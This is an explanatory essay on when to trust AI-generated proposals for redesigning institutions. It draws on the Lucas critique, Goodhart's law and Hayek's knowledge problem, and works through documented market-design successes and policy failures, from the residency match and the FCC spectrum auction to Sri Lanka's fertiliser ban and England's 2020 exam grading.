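# When to trust AI proposals to redesign institutions whose behaviour cannot be predicted

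## Why a redesigned institution can surprise its designers

An institution is a set of rules for how large numbers of people deal with one another, together with the bodies that enforce those rules. Markets, tax systems and courts are all institutions. Governments and companies often redesign institutions, and they can now get proposals for new rules from artificial intelligence (AI) systems as well as from officials and consultants. As was true before AI, a designer can write down all the rules and still not know what people will do under them.

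A town has to fill three secondary schools. Its admissions institution includes the education authority, the appeals panel and the law they apply. The mechanism is the part of the institution that one can write as a procedure, which sets out what people may report or do and what outcome follows. Here, each family submits a list of schools in order of preference. Each school admits the families that listed it first, by lottery if there are too many, before it considers those that listed it second.

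Suppose a family values the Abbey school at 10, the Bridge school at 8 and the Castle school at 0. Abbey has one place for every two families that list it first. Bridge has room for every family that lists it first, but no places for anyone else. If the family lists the schools honestly, it has an even chance of Abbey or Castle, worth 5 on average. If it lists Bridge first, it is certain to get Bridge, worth 8. So the family misreports its preferences, and the authority concludes from the lists that Bridge is more popular than it is. The town reaches an equilibrium when no participant can gain by changing only their own behaviour, which here means their list of schools.

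Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a wanted result. It often aims at a truthful mechanism, under which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. A redesign changes the mechanism, the bodies that enforce it, or both. Even if the town adopted a truthful procedure that fits on one page, it could not tell from the procedure how many families will move house, appeal or go private in response.

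### Analyst, designer and decision-maker

An AI system can act as an analyst, a designer or a decision-maker in a redesign, and these roles require very different amounts of trust. An analyst gathers and summarises evidence about options that people already have in mind. Its users must trust that it found the relevant studies and described them fairly, which they can check by opening the studies. A designer proposes the rules, so people must also trust that it pursued the right objective and predicted well enough how others will respond. A decision-maker sets or applies rules without a person approving each step, so people must also trust that somebody will notice a bad result and have the power to undo it. An AI system that drafts legislation acts as a designer or a decision-maker, depending on how closely legislators read the draft.

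Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has tried using AI as an analyst inside government. Its tool, Policy Atlas, finds and summarises policy research from around the world. According to Nesta, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) rates each policy from one to five for strength of evidence and for predicted impact, with a short explanation. A five for evidence means a robust randomised trial with a large sample. A five for impact also means strong causal evidence, so an official who reads it as "large effect" would be mistaken.

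*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports on pilots in which officials tried an AI tool on live policy questions. Ten of the users came from the Cabinet Office and 40 from the Department of Health and Social Care. Users mostly valued the tool for helping them get oriented quickly and compare what other countries had tried. One research officer at the health department said it had saved a great deal of time on an urgent request, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. The developers accept that the tool does not replace an analyst or a full appraisal. Their evidence comes from usage data, chat channels and short interviews, which can show that officials found material faster but very little about whether they made better decisions. Nesta is also repeating some of its own earlier systematic reviews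 with the tool and comparing the results. This is a fair test of AI as an analyst, but an AI's proposal for redesigning an institution cannot be tested this way in advance if nobody has yet lived under the new rules.

### Four sources of surprise

People change what they do when the rules change, and forecasts built on the old behaviour then fail. The economist Robert Lucas gave this point its standard form in 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, examined the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In simplified notation, such a model has the form

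y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)).

Economists model next year's economy as depending on this year's economy, policy, chance events, and a set of numbers that summarise how households and firms behave. They estimate these numbers from past data, then use the model to predict the effects of a new policy. But the numbers reflect decisions people made while they expected the old policy. A new policy rule changes these numbers, and the model doesn't account for the change.

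Lucas worked through the case of an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new machinery. The usual forecast treated the credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has an extra reason to buy now, because it can bring forward purchases it would have made later. For a credit that lasts a single year, the true effect on the capital stock that firms want exceeds the usual forecast by a factor of

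[1 + r + q(1 − d)] / (r + d),

where r is the cost of capital, d is the yearly rate at which machines wear out, and q is the chance that an absent credit returns the next year. Lucas set r at 0.14 and d at 0.15. If the credit returns almost every time, the factor is about 7. If it stays away for five years on average, the factor is about 4.5. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and thought that a more realistic lag would probably lower the figure, though the true effect might well remain several times the forecast.

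A model's good record at forecasting under the present rules is no evidence that it can forecast under different ones; Lucas granted that the models of the day predicted the next few quarters well. People's responses are easier to predict when the change is an announced rule that they understand. Their responses to a series of improvised decisions are almost impossible to predict, because the people affected and the forecaster are guessing at different things.

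A measure can also become unreliable once it is used as a target. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply, relying on relationships in past data. Those relationships then broke down, and the economist Charles Goodhart recalled, in a passage reproduced in *goodharts law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He presented this as a half-joking law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, by which a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper adds that a metric can fail in several distinct ways when it is pursued past the point where doing so helps. An AI designer that searches a vast number of possible rules for the one with the highest score puts a great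 deal of this pressure on the score.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a number counts in public decisions, the more it will be corrupted and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors were paid according to how much pupils' test scores rose. They taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. This changed what the children were taught, and the scores stopped measuring what they had learned.

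A redesign can also surprise its designers because they cannot know everything the institution relies on. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) accepts that a body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argues that they cannot command all the knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone else knows of a machine standing idle. Such facts change daily, and statistics lose them because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality. Prices still transmit their effects. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. A reform that fixes the price, or moves the decision to a central office, shuts this knowledge out. The designers had no record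 of it, so they learn what they have removed when shortages appear. Nobody could have written some of this knowledge down for them. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower's request but could not list the cues.

Even a designer who knew everyone's aims might not be able to predict the outcome, because the same rules can support several equilibria. Suppose 1,000 traders each owe 100 in tax. The tax office spots every false return but has the staff to pursue only 50, and a trader it pursues pays the tax plus a fine of 500. If everyone else is honest, a lone cheat is certain to pay 600, so honesty is cheaper. If everyone else cheats, the chance of being pursued is one in twenty, so a cheat pays 30 on average and cheating is cheaper. Universal honesty and universal cheating are therefore both equilibria under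 the same law, and which one a country gets depends on what its traders expect of each other. A new filing system with a chaotic first year could change those expectations and move the country from one equilibrium to the other, even if the fines and staffing stayed the same.

### What data and reasoning can reduce

More work can reduce some of this uncertainty. The town can survey families about what they would do if they lost their first choice. A competent analyst, human or AI, can work out in advance that the old school rule rewards dishonesty or that the tax law has two equilibria. In Lucas's tax credit example, a model that includes firms' expectations corrects much of the error.

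Some uncertainty about how a redesigned institution will behave remains however good the analysis, at least until the rules take effect, because people have not yet made some of the choices that affect the result or invented some of the strategies they will use. An AI system can find some of those strategies early by searching for loopholes before the launch, but participants can use similar systems to search for longer afterwards.

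Sunstein (2024) explains the limit slightly differently in *The AI Calculation Debate*. He argues that AI cannot make some predictions because it lacks adequate data, not because the outcomes are random. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) summarises one of his main examples, a prediction contest in which 160 research teams applied machine learning to years of unusually rich data on families with unmarried parents. Their predictions of the families' later outcomes were "only slightly better" than chance. The contest took place in the 2010s, and current systems might get more out of the same records, but they could not recover events that were never recorded. Sunstein allows that AI may still give an accurate range of probabilities. Better systems will narrow some of those ranges, but others will stay wide.

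A forecast often needs to give only a range. A transport authority does not need to know which drivers will change their route if it has a fair idea of how many will. Hayek argued in his essay, however, that totals look steady because people constantly adjust, as when one supplier steps in after another fails, and not because of the law of large numbers. If so, a reform that restricts people's freedom to adjust may also remove the steadiness the forecast relied on.

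### Whether capable AI overcomes Hayek's problem

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local, unspoken knowledge into data that a headquarters can hold, and it raises the amount of data that a headquarters can process. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each with an asset such as a café. Central coordination multiplies the return on effort by λ, while α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the return a manager could earn alone. If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the manager should own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion in the language of property rights. If it can, and if headquarters can process K of the N assets, then with identical managers central ownership is sure to do better once

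λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés, α at one half and a headquarters that can handle ten cafés, this threshold is a fifteenfold gain from coordination. If headquarters can handle all 100, a gain of about one half is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to early cases of the shift, such as Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters ran a system in the 1980s that prescribed when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples.

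They also acknowledge that AI handles rare situations and idiosyncratic tastes less well, and that machines dealing with one another multiply the contingencies any plan has to cover. They expect such exceptions to shrink as a share of the economy. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local operators. Much of a café chain's knowledge about marketing and supply is held at headquarters, and an independent owner with a capable AI system could do without the chain.

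That exchange is about who should decide. Another reply, that some of the relevant knowledge does not exist until people act, matters more for prediction. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, grants that AI collects existing information very well but argues that it cannot collect knowledge that arises only through purposeful action. Cosmos Institute's example is the Sony Walkman of 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the demand arose partly because the product existed. Both works rely in places on weaknesses of AI, such as poor social reasoning, and those passages become more outdated with every new model. The Walkman argument does not depend on those weaknesses, but it proves less than Cosmos Institute wants. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita guessed right after noticing that people carried large stereos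 to the beach. An AI system might guess as well or better, though neither could have confirmed the guess before the launch.

Hayek was arguing against a plan for a whole economy, and most redesigns are far more modest. A school admissions rule leaves families to judge schools and only processes the lists they submit. Hayek's objection therefore applies most strongly to proposals that take decisions away from the people who have the relevant knowledge.

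### The decision

A minister, regulator or head of an exchange who receives such a proposal has to decide whether to adopt it, how far and how fast, without a forecast that settles the matter. Rejecting it does not remove the uncertainty, because prices, technology and population keep changing under the existing rules, and people keep looking for gaps in those rules. Lucas noted that forecasters kept having to re-estimate their equations and rarely used data from before 1947, so even the behaviour they had studied most closely kept changing. The existing rules do have a record, and uncertainty tends to grow the further a proposal departs from anything already tried, a relation that economists have modelled formally. But that record reflects the conditions of its time, and keeping the old rules relies on those conditions lasting.

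## Redesigns that worked: matching, kidney exchange and auctions

Economists have redesigned several markets without being able to fully predict how people would respond, and some of the new rules have worked well. The best-documented cases involve matching people to places or selling licences.

### The residency match

Each year about 20,000 new doctors in the United States start hospital training posts called residencies. In the 1940s hospitals competed for students by hiring earlier and earlier, until they were typically signing contracts two years before the job began. A national clearinghouse ended this in the early 1950s. After interviews, applicants and hospitals submit ranked lists to the clearinghouse, which uses a fixed procedure to assign applicants to hospitals.

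Clearinghouses tend to last when they produce stable matchings, according to the evidence that Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, gathered from this and similar markets. A matching is stable if no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If such a pair exists, they have a reason to make a private deal, and early hiring can start again. In a simple market, a procedure called deferred acceptance always gives a stable result. Suppose three applicants and three hospitals, with one post each, submit these lists:

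| Who is ranking | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Harbour | Lakeside | Northgate |
| Ben | Northgate | Lakeside | Harbour |
| Chloe | Harbour | Northgate | Lakeside |
| Harbour | Ben | Ana | Chloe |
| Lakeside | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Northgate | Chloe | Ben | Ana |

In one version the applicants propose. Ana and Chloe apply to Harbour, and Ben applies to Northgate. Harbour holds Ana's application and rejects Chloe. Chloe then applies to Northgate, which ranks her above Ben and drops him. Ben applies to Lakeside, and the procedure stops with Ana at Harbour, Ben at Lakeside and Chloe at Northgate. Chloe would still rather be at Harbour, but Harbour ranks Ana higher and would not agree to take Chloe instead.

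If the hospitals propose instead, each makes an offer to its first choice and the procedure stops at once. Ana goes to Lakeside, Ben to Harbour and Chloe to Northgate. This matching is stable too, but Ana and Ben do worse. Ana could have done better by listing only Harbour. Lakeside would then have made an offer to Ben, who prefers it to Harbour, and Harbour would have made an offer to Ana. When applicants propose in a simple market, no applicant can gain from a trick like this.

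The American clearinghouse used a procedure in which hospitals did most of the proposing. In the mid-1990s student groups objected that the procedure favoured hospitals and that applicants could game it. In 1995 the clearinghouse's board commissioned a new version from Alvin Roth, an economist, and Elliott Peranson, of a company that runs matching services.

Theory alone could not settle the design, because about 4% of applicants took part as couples who wanted two jobs near each other. Suppose Harbour rejects another applicant, Dev, to hold Ana. A different hospital then drops Ana's husband, so the couple moves on together to the next pair of jobs on their joint list, and Harbour has lost Ana and rejected Dev unnecessarily. With couples in the market, a stable matching may not exist, and no procedure can both find one whenever it exists and make honest reporting of preferences the best strategy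 for everyone.

Roth and Peranson compared their task to building a suspension bridge, where Newton's physics gives the shape of the cables but an engineer must also work out how much metal fatigue, soil and wind matter. They measured the complications in their own market by re-running the match on the lists submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. The new procedure admits applicants one at a time and repairs each instability as it appears. Changing the order of admission altered the result for at most 12 of 22,937 applicants. Admitting couples last caused the fewest endless loops, so the designers chose that order. The procedure found a stable matching in every one of these trials.

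Switching from the old procedure to the new one changed the result for between 14 and 21 applicants a year, or about one in a thousand. Over the five years, 65 of these 91 applicants did better and 26 did worse. However, people had written their preference lists under the old rules and might write different ones under the new, which is Lucas's objection to forecasts from past data. Roth and Peranson therefore also estimated how many applicants could have gained by shortening their lists, and found very few under either procedure. They attributed this to applicants having time to interview at only a small fraction of the hospitals, which leaves few other stable matchings they could reach by shortening their lists.

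The board chose the new procedure in 1997, and the first match under it took place in March 1998. The new procedure was a cautious change to a clearinghouse that had already run for more than forty years, so the 1950s design deserves much of the credit.

### Schools and kidneys

Deferred acceptance would also fix the admissions rule in the town with the Abbey, Bridge and Castle schools. Boston used a similar rule until 2005, when it switched to deferred acceptance. Under that system, Bridge would provisionally accept the families with the best lottery numbers, whether they had listed it first or second, so trying for Abbey first would not hurt a family's chances at Bridge. Parents could safely list their true preferences, which would give the authority better information about which schools they want, but Abbey would have no more places.

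Kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. American law forbids paying for kidneys, but two such patients can swap donors. Roth and his fellow economists Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published matching methods for these swaps from 2004. At first the exchange platforms mostly arranged cycles of two or three patient-donor pairs. The cycles were short because surgeons operated on everyone in a cycle simultaneously, so that no pair would give a kidney and then fail to receive one.

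Platforms later relied more on chains. A chain begins with someone who offers a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. Each patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so if a donor backs out, the chain breaks but no patient's donor has given a kidney without the patient receiving one. The operations can therefore be months apart. The platforms learned from running exchanges that donors rarely backed out, and changed their methods accordingly. By 2019, chains accounted for about 90% of transplants at the largest American platform.

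Hospitals did not always cooperate with national exchanges. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) examined records of all American transplants and found that 62% of exchange transplants involved patients and donors from a single hospital. Many of these swaps used pairs who would have been easy to match elsewhere. If a hospital swaps donors between two easy-to-match pairs, two patients receive kidneys. On a national platform, each of those pairs might have swapped with a hard-to-match pair from another hospital, giving four transplants in total. The hospital's own patients receive kidneys either way, and it avoids the platform's fees and paperwork by matching them itself.

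A platform could correct this by giving hospitals credit for the extra transplants that their pairs make possible. The platforms instead rewarded a hospital according to how likely its own patients were to get a match. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that fixing the market's faults would add between 240 and 500 transplants a year to a total of about 800, a rise of 30 to 63%. They thought that, under certain assumptions, requiring hospitals to use national platforms could achieve most of this increase. They could not tell from their data how strongly hospitals would respond to better rewards, so their estimate of the transplants being lost is firmer than any forecast of how many a points scheme would recover.

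### Television channels for mobile broadband

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio frequencies, wanted to move some of them from television to wireless internet. A wireless company needs the same frequencies across a wide area, so a single station can block the sale. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, illustrate the problem with an example of three stations in a line. The northern and southern stations use channel 4, and the central one uses channel 3 to avoid interference. Suppose channel 4 is worth 10 to a wireless company, while the northern station values its licence at 3 and the southern at 4. The sale should go ahead, because the company values the channel more than the two stations do combined. But the northern owner can hold out for almost 6, which is what remains if the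 southern owner gets 4, and the southern owner can likewise hold out for almost 7. Together they would then be asking for nearly 13, which is more than the company would pay, so the sale can fail.

Congress weakened this hold in 2012 by guaranteeing each station only the right to reach its audience without interference on some channel, not necessarily its present one. If the northern and southern owners asked too much, the FCC could now buy out the central station and move the other two to channel 3.

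The FCC offered each station a high price and lowered it round by round. An owner could stay in, or leave for good and go on broadcasting. Once the remaining channels had no room for a station, its price stopped falling and its owner stood to receive that amount. Someone who owned one station could bid well simply by staying while the price was above what the licence was worth to them and leaving when it dropped below. An owner of several stations could sometimes do better by keeping one out of the auction to push up the price of the others.

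Before cutting the price it offered a station, the FCC had to check whether that station could still fit on the air. This depended on 2.7 million constraints among 2,993 American and Canadian stations. The best existing software of its type solved about 80% of these problems within a minute. The design team generated more than a million practice problems from simulated auctions, then had a computer search a huge range of software configurations for those that did best on them. The resulting software solved over 96%. When it ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as unable to fit and froze its price. That could cost the government money but could not produce an unworkable channel plan. The FCC could rely on software that a machine had largely configured because a computer can easily check any plan against the constraints, and the auction rules limited the harm from a missing answer.

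Nobody had to predict how much spectrum the FCC's auction would clear, because the rules provided for lowering the target if wireless companies' bids didn't cover the TV stations' prices. Bidding began in 2016 with a target of 126 megahertz (MHz). The stations' prices totalled $86.4 billion and the wireless companies bid only $23.5 billion, so the FCC lowered the target. The bids covered the stations' prices on the fourth attempt, with 84 MHz cleared. The FCC sold 70 MHz for $19.8 billion, left 14 MHz for unlicensed devices and paid the stations $10.05 billion.

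Starting with too high a target and then lowering it was itself expensive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues later simulated the auction and found that this raised average payments to stations by 4 to 50% compared with starting at the right target. The range is wide partly because it depends on what the stations were worth to their owners, which the simulations had to assume. These assumptions also affect the results for a disputed rule that offered less to stations with small audiences. Dropping the rule would have raised costs by as much as 39% under one set of assumed values but lowered them slightly under the other. At the time of the study, only the FCC's auction had used this design, so no second auction could help decide between the assumptions.

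### Auctions that went wrong

New Zealand began selling rights to radio spectrum in 1989, using sealed bids. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In theory this is a truthful mechanism, at least for a single licence, because a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what they pay. McAfee reports in *Auction Design for the Real World* that one bidder offered NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another offered NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The government had set no minimum price, and there was little competition in these cases. Voters could see the gap because the government also published the bids, as it did for a 1990 tender in the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering*.

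Selling similar licences through simultaneous sealed bids also forced bidders to guess which licences to bid on. In one sale of seven television licences, a betting agency bid NZ$401,000 on each of six and won only one, for NZ$100,000. Sky Network Television paid NZ$401,000 for each of four similar licences. The highest bid for the seventh licence, on which the agency had not bid, was NZ$255,124, so the agency would have won it with another bid of NZ$401,000.

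The government later switched to open auctions, in which bidders could watch the price of every lot rise and move between lots. The first took place in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. The sealed tenders may have lost less money than the anecdotes suggest. Crandall's *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* (1998) found that, after adjusting for population, the country's mobile phone licences sold for prices very similar to those in America's open auctions.

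Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, argues that most auction theory matters less in practice than whether bidders collude, deter others from entering or drive rivals out. The theory mostly assumes a fixed number of bidders who act independently. The NZ$6 sale supports his argument, since a proof that people will bid honestly does not help if only one serious bidder appears.

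Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, used a worse design to buy medical equipment. It accepted the lowest bids until it had covered demand, set the price at the median of the accepted bids, and let winners withdraw once they knew the price. Suppose it needs seven units, so that the fourth-lowest bid sets the price. A supplier with a cost of 800 can safely bid the minimum of 50, because it can sell if the price ends up above 800 and withdraw otherwise. If four suppliers do this, the price is 50 and nobody delivers anything.

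Merlob, Plott and Zhang, in *The CMS Auction*, tested a simplified version of Medicare's auction on students, who played suppliers with random costs between 100 and 1,000. About one bid in five was at the minimum. The buyer got all seven units in only 3 of 138 rounds, and none in about a fifth of them. The researchers also ran a standard truthful auction, which paid every winner the lowest rejected bid and held them to their offers. The buyer then got all seven units every time, at close to the competitive price. Changing only the price rule or only the withdrawal rule did not work. When students were paid the lowest rejected bid but could still withdraw, the buyer got everything it needed in only 9 of 24 rounds. When bids were binding but the median still set the price, the buyer got everything it needed, but some suppliers had to sell at a loss.

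The real auction involved many products and larger suppliers, so these percentages are not a forecast for Medicare. But the reason for the low bids applies equally to large suppliers. Australia had already had a similar problem when it sold satellite television licences without asking for deposits. Bidders withdrew their highest offers, and the price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million.

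The same experiments showed that people do not always report their costs truthfully, even when the mechanism makes it in their interest to do so. In the standard auction, 78% of bids at the California Institute of Technology were within 30 units of the supplier's cost, compared with 54% and 68% in two larger sessions at the University of Maryland. The auction still worked well, because most of the errors did not change who sold. But an authority that used the bids to estimate suppliers' costs would have been misled. A proof that honesty is in participants' interest describes their incentives, but they may not understand or believe it.

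### What the successes shared

The successful redesigns had the narrow task of deciding who got which post, kidney or channel. The designers knew who the participants were and could see results within months or a few years. For the residency match, they could also test the new rules on past lists. They, or others who knew the market, stayed to study what went wrong.

The New Zealand and Medicare auctions also had narrow tasks, identifiable bidders and quick results. These conditions made bad design easy to see but did not prevent it. New Zealand had changed its method within seven years. A fault can stay hidden even in a favourable setting, as happened in kidney exchange. A platform's records contain only the pairs that hospitals submit, so Agarwal and colleagues needed national data to find the pairs that hospitals had withheld.

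The good designs differ from the bad ones more clearly in whether the designers considered everything participants were free to do. Applicants can make private deals, winning bidders can withdraw, and rivals can stay away. Roth and Peranson built their procedure around the risk of private deals and tested whether applicants could game it. Medicare had already begun pilot auctions when an experiment with 56 students, in four sessions of an hour and a half, showed the effect of letting winners withdraw. That experiment would have been cheap to run before the first pilot. When an AI system proposes the rules, a regulator can ask for the same kind of test, and for the rules to be run on the market's past data if there is any.

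Much of this record comes from people with a stake in it. Roth and Peranson evaluated their own procedure, and Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal had advised the FCC on the auction they describe. Roth's (2009) survey of market design concentrates on markets that he and his colleagues helped build. Their involvement does not make the figures wrong. The FCC's receipts are public, and its advisers published the estimate that one of its rules may have raised the cost by up to half.

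Selection is a more serious problem. A board that rejects a new design, or drops it after a disappointing year, has little reason to write a paper about it. Spectacular failures such as the NZ$6 licence do get attention, so mediocre results are the most likely to be missing. Estimating how often redesigns succeed would require following up every proposal, including those that nobody adopted. Well-known cases can show a minister what careful design involves, but they can't be used to reliably estimate the chance that the next proposal will work.

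## Large redesigns imposed at once: failures and exceptions

Governments sometimes change a whole institution for everyone it covers on a single date. The best-known examples are mostly failures, so they are as unrepresentative as the successes in market design. They are still useful because auditors and researchers have worked out what the planners expected and what they could have noticed sooner.

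### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise offenders who are serving sentences in the community or have recently left prison. In 2013 the Ministry of Justice set out to replace the 35 public trusts that did this work. A new public service took the high-risk offenders, and from February 2015 private owners ran 21 companies that supervised the rest. Part of the companies' pay depended on whether reoffending fell. The ministry expected a fall of 3.7 percentage points and a net benefit to society of £10.4 billion over seven years, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019).

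The ministry ended two prison pilots early and abandoned others planned in the community because ministers wanted to proceed with the contracts. Clinks (2019), which represents charities working in criminal justice, reports that a parliamentary committee found the ministry had rushed so it could sign them before the 2015 election.

Most of the companies' income came from fees for the work that courts sent them. The ministry had modelled a 2% fall in this work, but two years into the contracts the volume was 16% to 48% lower than expected. The ministry had also assumed that only 20% of the companies' costs were fixed, and later accepted that the share was 77%. Suppose a company has income and costs of £100 million, and a 30% fall in work cuts its income to £70 million. If 20% of its costs are fixed, it still spends £76 million and loses £6 million, but if 77% are fixed, it spends £93 million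 and loses £23 million.

When they bid, the companies expected a combined profit of £269 million. By March 2018 they were forecasting a loss of £294 million, and the ministry decided to end the contracts 14 months early. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, puts the cost of ending them early at £467 million. The National Audit Office gives that figure as the total extra cost, of which £296 million came from changes to the contracts and at least £171 million from ending them.

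Reoffences per reoffender rose by 22% between 2011 and March 2017, a figure critics often cite. It covers all offenders, including those nobody was supervising, and more than half of the rise came before the companies took over. The share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points over the same period. Neither number isolates the effect of the reform, and without a full pilot the ministry had nothing to compare the companies with.

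The shortage of work was an early signal of trouble. The auditors reported it in April 2016, 14 months after the companies took over, but the ministry did not change the contracts until 2017. Gilbert argues that nobody could have had an early signal because reoffending data take two years to arrive, but that is true only of reoffending.

### California's electricity market

In 1996 California passed a law opening its electricity industry to competition, which legislators expected to lower prices. From 1998 the private utilities bought power in a short-term wholesale market, where prices could move freely, and sold it to households at prices the state had fixed. The state also barred them from signing long-term contracts to buy power (*The California Meltdown*, Harvard Magazine, 2001). The utilities therefore had to commit to a selling price before they knew what the power would cost them.

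Wholesale prices rose sharply in June 2000. Borenstein (2002), in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets*, points out that demand for electricity hardly responds to price, while generators can't produce beyond their capacity and storage is very expensive. Sellers can therefore charge very high prices when supply is tight. Suppose the state needs 100 units of power on a hot afternoon and all its power stations can produce 105. A company that owns 10 of those units knows that its rivals can supply only 95. Buyers need at least 5 units from it at almost any price, and households have no reason to use less because their bills stay the same.

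By September 2000 California's utilities were paying nearly three times as much for power as they could charge for it, according to NBER's *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms* (2001). Generators then became reluctant to sell to companies that might never pay them, and prices rose further that winter. Regulators raised retail prices by 40%, but Pacific Gas & Electric, one of the largest utilities, still filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, according to Resources' *Drawing Lessons from the California Power Crisis*.

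The economist Paul Joskow, in research summarised by NBER, blamed California's electricity crisis on the way the state carried out its reform, bad luck and poor government responses, rather than on deregulation itself. No other electricity reform had combined full reliance on a short-term market with free wholesale prices and fixed retail prices, so the crisis is weak evidence about large market reforms in general. *The Trouble With Electricity Markets* recommends retail prices that give customers a reason to cut back, and long-term contracts. A generator that has already sold most of its output at a price agreed by contract gains much less by driving up the daily price.

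Borenstein describes the market's first two years as fairly smooth, whereas Harvard Magazine says it was in trouble well before the summer of 2000. Even two calm years would have been a poor test, because fixed retail prices hurt a utility only when wholesale prices rise above them. Before the market opened, regulators could have worked out what would happen to the utilities if wholesale prices doubled.

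### Buses in Santiago and fertiliser in Sri Lanka

Chile's capital, Santiago, replaced its entire bus network overnight on 10 February 2007. Planners had used computer models to design the new routes and expected savings to keep fares stable. About 5,500 buses replaced 8,000 old ones, according to Time's *The Mass Transit System from Hell*.

A smaller fleet can provide the same service if each bus finishes its route faster. If a round trip takes 60 minutes, 12 buses are enough to run one every 5 minutes. If traffic stretches the trip to 90 minutes, the same 12 buses can run only one every seven and a half minutes. Santiago's design included separate bus lanes, and stops where passengers would pay before boarding, both of which save time. At launch, the city had almost none of the lanes and none of the stops. Passengers also had little information about the new routes. Many of them switched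 to the metro, which had to carry twice as many people as before.

The planners had intended to phase in the new buses, lanes and ticketing over a year before changing all the routes and fares together. The government changed the routes and fares anyway, although the lanes were obviously missing. Gómez-Lobo (2012), in *The ups and downs of a public transport reform*, also found mistakes in the contracts and in the bodies responsible for the system, and ranked the result among Chile's most important social and political crises since its return to democracy. A better computer-designed route map would not have fixed these problems.

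In April 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned imports of chemical fertiliser with immediate effect, expecting farmers to use organic fertiliser instead. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* later estimated how much organic fertiliser the country had or could produce, and found that this would not meet the needs of the main crops in any scenario it examined. The government could have done this calculation before the ban without predicting anyone's behaviour, and an AI analyst could now do it quickly.

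In a survey by Abeysinghe, Amarasekara and colleagues (2021), 64% of farmers supported the move away from chemicals, but 85% expected a smaller harvest under the restrictions and 78% wanted more than a year to adapt. The results came out in September, when farmers sow the main rice crop. The government began to lift the ban in November.

Rice yields in that main season were about 34% lower than a year earlier, according to the Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season*. Farmers had harvested a record area, so unplanted fields did not cause the loss. Over the two seasons after the ban, output fell from 5.15 million tonnes to 3.39 million, then recovered only to 4.51 million the next year, according to official figures in The Morning. The ban cannot account for all of this, because farmers planted the second of those crops after the government had lifted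 the ban, while the prices of their other supplies were rising sharply.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank pupils in each subject. Using the predicted grades alone would have raised the share of A levels (exams that pupils take at 18) with the top grade from 7.7% to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to keep results close to those of earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the model.

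For each school and subject, the model set the share of pupils who would get a given grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who did so in recent years. The model also predicted this share from pupils' earlier exam results, using national patterns, which gave q for the 2020 pupils and p for their predecessors. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were available, using the lower of the two groups' figures. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils got a B or better, q is 43.7%, p is 38.3% and r is 0.89. P is therefore 47.5%, so in a class of 35 the top 17 pupils get at least a B and the pupil ranked 18th gets a C, however good their work is.

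Ofqual back-tested its model by using data from earlier years to predict the grades of 2019, which were already known. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the true result, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entrants. But a difference of one grade can lose someone a university place. Teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by the marks they actually got. The test could therefore check whether the model gave each school roughly the right mix of grades, but not whether teachers would rank their pupils correctly.

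Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August 2020. Its grading model had lowered 39.1% of teachers' predicted grades, mostly by one grade, according to Research Professional News (2020). Four days later Ofqual abandoned the model and let pupils have their teachers' grades. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that these averaged about half a grade higher than the results of earlier years.

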